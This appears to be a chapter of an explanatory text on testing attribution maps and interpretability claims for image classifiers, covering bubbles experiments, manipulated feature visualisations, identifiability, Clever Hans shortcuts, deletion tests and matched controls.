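Murray and Gold repeated the task with bubbles. Three students each judged at least 2,400 images, which appeared for a fifth of a second behind masks with about 30 small openings. In the control condition, all three now used two or three discs, and one student used only one disc even in the condition with the illusory square. The natural explanation is that people use whatever is visible. The bubbles maps were also necessarily blank between the discs, because revealing an empty area cannot help anyone judge the image. The maps therefore give no sign that people use the illusory contours.

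The experiment compares small groups of different people. The displays also differed, as the discs turned by 10 degrees in the bubbles version but by less than 2 in the original. Murray and Gold report replicating the original results with turns of up to 8 degrees, so the larger turns are unlikely to explain the difference in results.

Gosselin and Schyns wrote a reply, which their opponents Murray and Gold (2004) summarise point by point in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*. According to their summary, Gosselin and Schyns objected that a linear observer is too simple a model for research on how people categorise what they see. They also argued that bubbles can recover the whole template after all, if each bubble is one pixel wide and the researcher divides the map by the difference between the two images. Murray and Gold answered that the linear model is a useful first approximation and that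 theirs was the only rigorous analysis of the method so far. The division is impossible where the two images are the same, and it magnifies the noise where they are nearly the same. At a pixel whose difference is 1% of the largest one, the noise in the estimate is 100 times as large as at the pixel with the largest difference.

On whether bubbles change people's strategy, Gosselin and Schyns reported a face experiment in which noise and bubbles gave roughly similar results. They also pointed out that objects often hide parts of one another in everyday life. Murray and Gold replied that finding no change of strategy in one task doesn't show that there is never a change, and that people don't normally see faces through 25 small holes. A further experiment, on how visible a face must be for people to recognise it, used 400 to 700 tiny bubbles instead of the usual 25 or so. Some part of every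 feature is nearly always visible through that many openings, so people have less reason to change strategy. This brings the two sides close to agreement, since Murray and Gold had proposed multiplying the image by noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, which leaves everything visible.

Murray and Gold's argument is stronger. They claimed only that bubbles can change strategies, which a single clear example is enough to show, and by their account the reply never discussed their example. They did not show how often such changes happen.

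A trained network follows a fixed rule, but the face classifier above shows that a fixed rule can have the same problem. Different inputs activate different parts of a network, and masked or very noisy images may be unlike anything in its training data. When Borji and Lin probed networks with pure noise, the networks assigned most of it to a few categories, which suggests that they were not processing it like ordinary images.

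Using weaker noise on real images reduces the risk, but the map then describes the classifier only near those images, and weaker noise changes fewer of its outputs. The multiplicative noise that Murray and Gold proposed also cannot change the black background of MNIST digits, where pixel values are zero, so the map contains no information about the background.

### Pictures judged by eye

Researchers sometimes trust a map or a synthetic image because it looks like something they recognise. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether this trust is justified for feature visualisations. A feature visualisation is an image that starts as random noise and is adjusted by a computer until it activates one unit of a network as strongly as possible. If the result looks like feathers, people conclude that the unit detects feathers.

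Geirhos and colleagues built networks in which this conclusion is wrong. They trained a small detector to distinguish natural photographs from synthetic images, which is easy, and attached it to a network. Let $E$ be the detector's output, 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Let $F$ be the activity of a unit that responds to feathers, $D$ the activity of one that responds to doughnuts, and $k$ a large constant. The new unit then computes, in effect,

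$$A=\max(0,\;D-kE)+\max(0,\;F-k(1-E)).$$

The first term is zero for photographs, so the unit responds to feathers, while the second is zero for synthetic images, so the unit responds to doughnuts. Its visualisation is therefore a doughnut, although it does not respond to doughnuts in any photograph. The same method can make a unit's visualisation look like the Mona Lisa. When the researchers manipulated all the units in the last layer of Inception-V1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

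Someone has to tamper with a network to build such a circuit, and Geirhos and colleagues say that this may rarely be plausible. Their more worrying result is that ordinary networks process natural images of a category and visualisations of it along largely different paths, which they found by comparing the units that each activates.

A probing map averages over random inputs instead of optimising one, so these results do not carry over directly. But a network can distinguish noise from photographs at least as easily as it can distinguish visualisations from them. It could therefore apply one rule to noisy images and another to clean ones, and the map would be significant and repeatable yet describe a rule the network never uses on real data. The comparison Geirhos and colleagues made would be a sensible check here too. If noisy queries and clean images of the same category activate different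 units, a map made from the queries is weak evidence about how the network classifies clean images.

Another mistake is to describe a bright area of the map by the object it covers. If the area lies over the eyes in a set of aligned faces, the map shows that the output depends on those pixels. Saying that the classifier uses "the eyes" claims more, because it suggests that the classifier detects eyes and would do so elsewhere in the image. If the 16-pixel patch in the running example lay over one eye, the classifier would still only add up brightness. A reflection on a pair of glasses would affect it as much as an open eye, and if the face moved a few pixels to one side, it would add up part of the cheek.

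The map's resolution also limits how precisely a researcher can name the feature it shows. In a bubbles map, the bubble blurs the result twice, which widens each point to about 1.4 times the width of the bubble. In the Kanizsa experiment, the widened point is about a third of a degree of visual angle across, and each disc is 1 degree across. In a face, blurring on a similar scale could easily merge an eye with its eyebrow, and the researcher would then be choosing between the two names by habit, not from the map.

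### Several explanations for the same queries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the common structure of these cases using the statistical idea of identifiability. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that predicts the answers to a chosen set of questions about the classifier. An explanation's error is the average difference between its predictions and the classifier's behaviour. The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate explanation has the smallest error. If several tie for the smallest error, the data give no basis for choosing between them, and the paper argues that a researcher should report them all.

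Two explanations can make the same predictions for every possible query of the chosen kind. The paper separates this problem from three others that are easy to confuse with it, whose remedies do not help here. With too few queries, the estimate varies from sample to sample, and more queries will fix that. If every candidate explanation fits badly, the researcher has considered the wrong kind of explanation, as when someone describes $\operatorname{sign}(x_1x_2)$ with a weighted sum. A measurement may also concern something other than the claim, as when someone uses a map of influence as evidence about the category.

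The smallest example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is a network with an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1, so the output always equals the input. Someone could explain this by saying that the signal passes through $A$, through $B$, or through both. All three explanations predict every output correctly, so trying more inputs cannot distinguish them. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the question either, because $A$ alone and $B$ alone are equally simple. Setting $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, which contradicts the explanation that only $B$ matters. Doing the same to $B$ rules out the explanation that only $A$ matters.

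Adding new kinds of question can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. Probing with independent noise separates pixels that always vary together in real images. But it changes only the input, so it cannot separate internal units that receive the same signal.

An explanation of one classifier may not hold for another, even if both make the same predictions on a dataset. Suppose that in every image of a dataset, two pixels are either both bright or both dark. One classifier returns the sign of the first pixel, another returns the sign of the second, and a third returns the sign of their sum. All three give the same answer for every image in the dataset, but with independent noise their maps are (0.80, 0), (0, 0.80) and (0.56, 0.56), and each map is correct for its classifier.

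Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs on real tables of data, using 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that gave the same predictions. The study ranked each model's features by their SHAP values, which are estimates of Shapley values. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two rankings had a correlation below 0.5, which the study counted as a substantial difference. Models of the same kind mostly agreed, but models of different kinds, such as linear models and those built from decision trees, often did not. In the paper's opening example, a tree-based model and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the logistic regression.

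The paper's explanation is that the models treat interactions differently. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature's weight and value. A tree-based model can learn that education matters more for people with long experience, and its SHAP values then depend on both features. According to a theorem in the paper, the gap between the two kinds of model does not disappear with more data if the true relationship contains an interaction.

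The 35.4% is not a general rate, because it depends on the 0.5 threshold and on which models are compared. When tree-based models had the same training data, their rankings had a correlation of 1.000. This suggests that they were practically the same model, so other pairs could easily fall short of that correlation. The models with different rankings predicted the same categories, but they were not identical functions, since they could differ in confidence and on inputs outside the data. Thackshanaramana notes that SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the features, so two models that agreed everywhere would have the same SHAP values.

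A significant map of one classifier is not evidence about other classifiers with the same accuracy, let alone about which features a person would need to do the task. Querying the same classifier more times cannot change this.

### What a significant map does show

A significant map is still good evidence that some pixels affect the classifier's output. The researcher draws the noise at random and independently for each pixel, so an association between a pixel and the output can come only from the pixel's effect or from chance. If the test has ruled out chance, changing that pixel changes the output on at least some inputs. This conclusion applies only to the classifier, base images and noise used in the test, but it is enough to refute any proposed strategy that ignores the pixel on those inputs.

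If a classifier's output depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels, however, a map made with Gaussian white noise recovers the weights up to a constant factor, even if the response to that sum is strongly non-linear. If the response ignores the sign of the sum, the map is blank. Murray and Gold add that many non-linear systems are nearly linear over a narrow range of stimuli, so a linear analysis is often adequate there. A researcher can test whether it is adequate for a particular classifier by checking how many of the classifier's outputs on new queries the map predicts.

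Maps are also useful for forming hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands because such work is meant to produce ideas for testing. Once the map in the running example has reduced 784 pixels to 16, the researcher can write down some plausible rules and compare them with the outputs. The map alone could not show whether the summing rule or the majority rule is right. But the two rules give different answers on about 21% of random queries, so the researcher can see which is right on about 210 of 1,000 queries.

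The shorter list also makes interactions easier to detect. Sixteen pixels form 120 pairs, so on new queries the Bonferroni threshold is 3.34 instead of 5.11, and an interaction of a given size needs fewer than half as many queries to reach it. But the list will not include a pixel that matters only in combination with others, like the two in the first example, so finding such pixels still requires testing all 306,936 pairs.

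## Testing a claimed strategy by intervention

A researcher can test a claimed strategy by altering the feature in new images and checking whether the output changes as the strategy predicts. The claim has to be specific enough that the test could disprove it. For example, the claim that the classifier adds up the 16 patch pixels and uses no others makes exact predictions, whereas the claim that it uses the patch rules out very little.

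### Four interventions

The table shows what the second claim predicts in the 784-pixel example, where every image is random noise.

| Intervention | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Remove the feature: replace the 16 patch pixels with fresh noise | The output changes on 50% of images |
| Keep only the feature: replace the other 768 pixels with fresh noise | The output never changes |
| Move the feature: swap the patch with another 16-pixel block | The output changes on 50% of images |
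| Transplant the feature: copy in the patch from an image with the opposite output | The output always changes |

Each intervention rules out different alternatives to the claimed strategy. A classifier that also used pixels outside the patch would fail the second test. One that searched the whole image for a bright block would usually give the same answer after the third intervention.

Removing the patch can't distinguish between two rules that both depend on it. A summing classifier that answers at random on about 21% of queries has the same expected map as one that takes a majority vote of the 16 pixels, and putting fresh noise in the patch changes half of either classifier's outputs. The size of a pixel's value matters only to the summing rule, so the researcher should change the sizes and keep the signs. Halving the noise at every bright patch pixel changes no votes, so the majority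 classifier still returns $+1$ on 50% of images. But the sum usually becomes negative, so the noisy summing classifier returns $+1$ on only about 22%. A hundred images are enough to distinguish between these predictions.

Before running the test, the researcher should write down the predictions, the method of altering the images and the smallest effect that would count. The test should use different images from those used to make the map.

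### Paired differences and matched controls

Almost any alteration can lower a classifier's score, so the researcher also needs to alter a control region in each image. The control region should match the feature in size and in distance from the centre, and altering it should change the pixel values about as much as altering the feature does. The result for each image is the difference between the two drops in score.

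Here are invented results for eight images, in percentage points of the score for the original category.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop after removing the feature | 31 | 24 | 18 | 40 | 9 | 27 | 3 | 22 |
| Drop after removing the control | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Difference | 25 | 22 | 13 | 32 | 5 | 24 | −4 | 21 |

The average difference is 17.25 points. If the feature matters no more than the control, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. A sign-flip test therefore compares the observed total, 138, with the totals from all $2^8=256$ ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the eight differences. Only two arrangements total at least 138, the observed one and the one with every sign positive, so the one-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008.

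If the researcher had said beforehand that an effect below 10 points would be too small to support the claim, they could test for a larger effect by subtracting 10 from every difference and repeating the sign-flip test. The new total is 58, and 19 of the 256 arrangements reach it, so the p-value is 0.07. This version of the test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average. The feature evidently matters more than the control, but eight images are too few to show that the effect exceeds 10 points. The 95% interval based on the t-distribution runs from about 7 to 27 points. With 40 images and the same average and spread, the lower end would be about 13.5 points.

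If several images come from the same photograph, the sign-flip test or bootstrap has to treat them as one unit.

### The Clever Hans case

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found an image classifier that recognised horses in a similarly indirect way.

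They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. A Fisher vector classifier summarises small-scale patterns in several parts of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two had almost the same average precision for horses, 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier, so these scores didn't reveal a problem.

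The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to make a relevance map for each photograph. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but on some photographs the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner. That corner contained a source tag, a copyright mark from a website with pictures of horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags in the years the dataset had been in use.

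Looking through maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called SpRAy to group them. It shrinks the maps to a common size, such as 20 by 20, links each map to those most like it, and applies spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix describing these links to estimate how many separate groups there are. For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. In one, the maps highlighted a horse and rider, and in another, hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. The maps in the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The network's maps and the photographs themselves each formed one main group, so the pattern was visible only in the Fisher vector classifier's maps.

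The researchers then removed the tag from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. The second edit is particularly convincing because it adds the feature without damaging anything else in the image and produces the specific error expected if the claim is true.

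These published edits were made to individual photographs, so they do not show how often the tag determines the answer. To estimate that, a researcher could add the tag to 100 photographs without horses, add an unrelated mark of the same size to copies of them, and compare the two horse scores for each photograph. The tag's position may also matter, because the classifier summarises different parts of the image separately. Putting the tag in a top corner would test this. The claim should be limited to photographs with the tag, because four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag and the classifier needs other cues for them, such as hurdles.

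SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps by eye. They had padded photographs into squares by repeating the border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network used the strips as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

Medical images contain similar shortcuts. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes a dataset of skin lesions in which colourful plasters appear next to the skin in only one category. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports on a study in which researchers inserted coloured patches into images that had none and removed existing patches by inpainting, in which software fills a gap to match its surroundings. The classifier based its benign diagnoses partly on the patches, and adding them to images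 of malignant lesions significantly increased misdiagnosis.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The source tag is a feature that a researcher can name and edit. To test a whole map, researchers usually delete pixels in the order the map ranks them. If $p(t)$ is the classifier's score for its original category after the top-ranked fraction $t$ of the pixels has gone, the deletion score is the area under the curve,

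$$\int_0^1 p(t)\,dt .$$

A low value is good because it means the score fell quickly. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a high value is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single number. It also measures the smallest deletion that changes the predicted category.

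In the running example, the curve can show the share of outputs that stay the same as fresh noise replaces the pixels. If the map ranks the 16 patch pixels first, the share falls to 50% after noise replaces only 2% of the image, and the area under the curve is about 0.50. If the order is random, 67% of outputs are still the same after noise replaces half of the image, and the area is about 0.69.

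A good map can fail the deletion test when the evidence is spread out. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of leaf diseases, deleting the regions chosen by two versions of Grad-CAM gave areas under the deletion curve of 0.356 and 0.340. Random deletion did more damage, with an area of 0.225. The paper explains that the leaf fills most of the frame, so plenty of diseased texture remains after one compact region is removed. The insertion test favoured the Grad-CAM maps. If the random control deleted scattered pixels, it also disrupted texture all over the leaf, and a compact control region would have been a fairer comparison.

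### Beating a map that ignores the classifier

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict test to maps that highlight parts of an image to explain the score given by a detector of AI-generated product photographs. A map counts as working only if deleting what it highlights lowers the detector's score more than deleting what the best trivial control highlights, and the lower end of a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference is above zero. The trivial controls, none of which uses the detector, are a random map, a blob in the centre and a map of the image's edges.

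The test set contained 368 triples, each with an original photograph, a version that an AI tool had edited, and a mask of the area the tool was asked to change. The triples came from only 217 different scenes. Resampling scenes instead of edited images widened the intervals by 5% to 64%, so treating near-duplicates as independent would have overstated the precision.

To compare maps, the researchers used 200 of the edited images and 60 fully generated ones. They ranked regions by each map, blurred them in that order and averaged the drop in the detector's score. They used the random map as the control for this test.

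| Result against the random map | Maps |
|---|---|
| Better on edited and on generated images | RISE, occlusion, attention rollout, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, region ensemble, pool occlusion, pool decomposition |
| Better on edited images only | Object region, compact region, raw attention, patch anomaly |
| Better on neither | Centre, edge, three variants of Grad-CAM |

Twelve of the 17 maps therefore passed on edited images and eight on generated ones. The strongest were RISE and occlusion, which hides one area at a time and records the change in score. Both perturb the input, as the test does. If all 17 maps were useless, fewer than one would pass on each set of images on average, so chance can't explain the result.

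The weaker passes are less certain. On edited images, the centre map beat the random map by an average of 0.037, with an interval that included zero. Patch anomaly passed with 0.051 and pool decomposition with 0.045, so a direct comparison might not have distinguished either from the centre map.

The result also depends on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited images as real, and no map beat the random map on that version. When a detector gives nearly the same answer for every image, there is little variation for any map to explain.

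Kuturin and colleagues also measured how well each map overlapped the edited area. The centre map scored 0.46 on a common overlap measure and occlusion scored 0.26, but only occlusion passed the deletion test. A map can therefore mark the right object without showing what affects the detector. The researchers describe their rule as necessary but not sufficient.

### Regions that preserve the prediction

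*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025) presents a method for choosing how much of an image to keep. The method uses conformal prediction, which uses past examples to set a threshold that will hold for a new example with a stated probability.

1. Make a feature map for each image in a calibration set.
2. For each image, find the highest threshold at which the pixels above it are enough to preserve the classifier's prediction when a fixed baseline value replaces the rest.
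3. Choose a common threshold low enough for about 95% of the calibration images.
4. In a new image, keep every pixel whose map value reaches the common threshold.

With 99 calibration images, the common threshold should be the 95th highest. If the new image comes from the same distribution, its own threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is at least as high as the common threshold is 95%. (The formula in the paper selects the 94th, which gives 94%. With the paper's calibration sets, the smallest of which has 936 images, the difference is only about 0.1 percentage points.)

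Alkhatib and Lowry state the guarantee as at most a 5% probability of leaving out a feature needed to preserve the prediction. Their proof also assumes that once a region preserves the prediction, restoring more pixels never changes it. Neural networks can violate this assumption. For example, a region that preserves the label "cat" may lose it when the pixels around the cat's ears are restored.

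This may be why the measured rates sometimes fell short. On photographs of cats and dogs, for one attribution method, regions chosen pixel by pixel preserved the prediction in only 79% of test images. Regions made of superpixels, which are small groups of similar neighbouring pixels, preserved it in about 95% to 100% of images, depending on the method.

The size of the region matters as much as the rate, because keeping the whole image always preserves the prediction. At the 95% level, the superpixel regions from FastSHAP, which trains a network to estimate Shapley values, covered 36% of a cat or dog photograph on average. Those from KernelSHAP covered 96%, so they give almost no information about which parts of the photograph matter to the prediction.

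A researcher should also check how the classifier labels the baseline image alone. If the classifier labels a blank image as a cat, even an empty region will "preserve" every cat prediction.

### Showing the masked images to people

In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) kept only the top-ranked pixels of each image and tested whether people could still recognise the object. They wanted to find out whether a network's maps also describe human vision.

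The first test of the method used networks alone, with 11 architectures and 12 attribution methods. When two networks had similar attribution maps, masked images tended to affect their accuracy in similar ways. A version of SmoothGrad did best on average, and deconvolution did worst.

The researchers then showed masked versions of 40 new images to 56 people for a tenth of a second each. After each image, people chose which of two objects they had seen. With the best method, they were right at least 84% of the time, even when only 5% of the pixels were visible.

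High accuracy shows that the visible pixels are sufficient, but people may normally use others. Muzellec and colleagues therefore also ran a stricter test, checking whether the images people found hard when masked were also the ones they found hard when intact. When people saw the whole object without its background, their accuracy was 93%, but the correlation with their performance on intact images was only 0.38. Bubbles masks reached a correlation of 0.56 at one level of visibility, but making them took about 36,000 human trials.

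The researchers say their masks outperformed bubbles. The evidence is stronger for accuracy (p = 0.016) than for the correlation (p = 0.07), and both tests treat visibility levels as separate observations although the images were the same. The researchers also report p = 0.009 for the difference between the best and worst attribution methods in matching human behaviour, but their t-value of 1.888 with 5 degrees of freedom gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06.

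### The problem of unnatural inputs

The main objection to deletion tests is that a classifier may react to the damage instead of the missing feature. *A matter of attitude* (2023) points out that nobody can truly delete a pixel, because its replacement value still enters the network's calculations. In MNIST the background is black, so blacking out the left-hand curves of an 8 can produce a convincing 3. The score for 8 then falls partly because the fill has created evidence for a 3.

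*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) compared ways of removing pixels from MNIST digits. Unnatural fill values and retraining both gave different results from replacement values drawn from the same distribution as the uninformative pixels. The paper concludes that deletion tests may be unreliable unless that distribution is known. It is known in the running example because the researcher designed the noise, but it has to be approximated for photographs.

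One response is to use several fills and trust only the results they share. When Kuturin and colleagues tested their earlier detector, replacing blur with the average colour reversed the sign of the advantage for their region-based maps. They did not repeat this check on the final detector, so the passes in the table hold only for blur. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, adds that results depend on the size of the deleted patches and on whether the researcher tracks the score for the predicted category or the true one.

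More natural fills reduce the problem. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses a method called ROAD, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so the gap has no sharp border. Inpainting can produce a more realistic image, but the software may put the feature back or add a new one, so the researcher has to inspect the results. With Kuturin and colleagues' triples, a researcher could restore the edited area from the original photograph, which would remove the edit without adding made-up content.

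Matched controls address the objection. In the eight-image example, filling the control region lowered the score by 4.5 points on average, which estimates the effect of the damage alone. The paired difference subtracts this effect. This works only if the fill is about equally disruptive in both regions, and a grey square may look far stranger on a face than on a wall.

Retraining includes the fill in the classifier's training data. In the remove-and-retrain test from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the researcher replaces the top-ranked pixels of every image with the average value, trains a new network from random weights on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several attribution methods did little better on this test than random rankings.

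But the new network is a different classifier. If the horse photographs had both a tag and a rider, a network retrained without the tag could learn to use the rider and be just as accurate, even if the original had relied entirely on the tag. The new network can also infer the category from the shape of the filled area. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes instead a substitute network trained on images in which each pixel is hidden with a probability of 50%. This network handles missing pixels better, but it is also not the classifier that the researcher wanted to explain.

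A transplant with a matched control is usually the better test of a claim about one existing classifier, because the edited input can still be an ordinary image, such as a car photograph with a small copyright mark.

### Backup features and other gaps

A classifier may have backup features that take over when the researcher removes the main one. Suppose it labels a photograph a horse if the photograph contains either a source tag or a rider. When both are present, removing either one alone leaves the label unchanged, so testing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both reveals the rule, but ten candidate features have 45 pairs to test, and a rule with two backups requires removing three features at once.

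Backup features also make a successful test harder to interpret. If removing the tag lowers the score by only 20 points because the classifier partly falls back on the rider, the drop understates what the tag contributed to the score for the intact photograph. Keeping only the tag can overstate its contribution, because the classifier might use the tag only when no horse is visible.

The network may also reach the same answer on an altered image through different internal computation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) investigates this by optimising maps directly for the insertion test and then examining the network's internal computation. A high insertion score shows that the visible pixels are enough to produce the output, but the network may process them differently when the rest of the image is missing.

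An intervention can distinguish between two rules only if they predict different results for it. For example, transplanting a strongly positive patch in which most pixels are bright does not show whether the classifier uses the summing rule or the majority rule, because both predict the same result.
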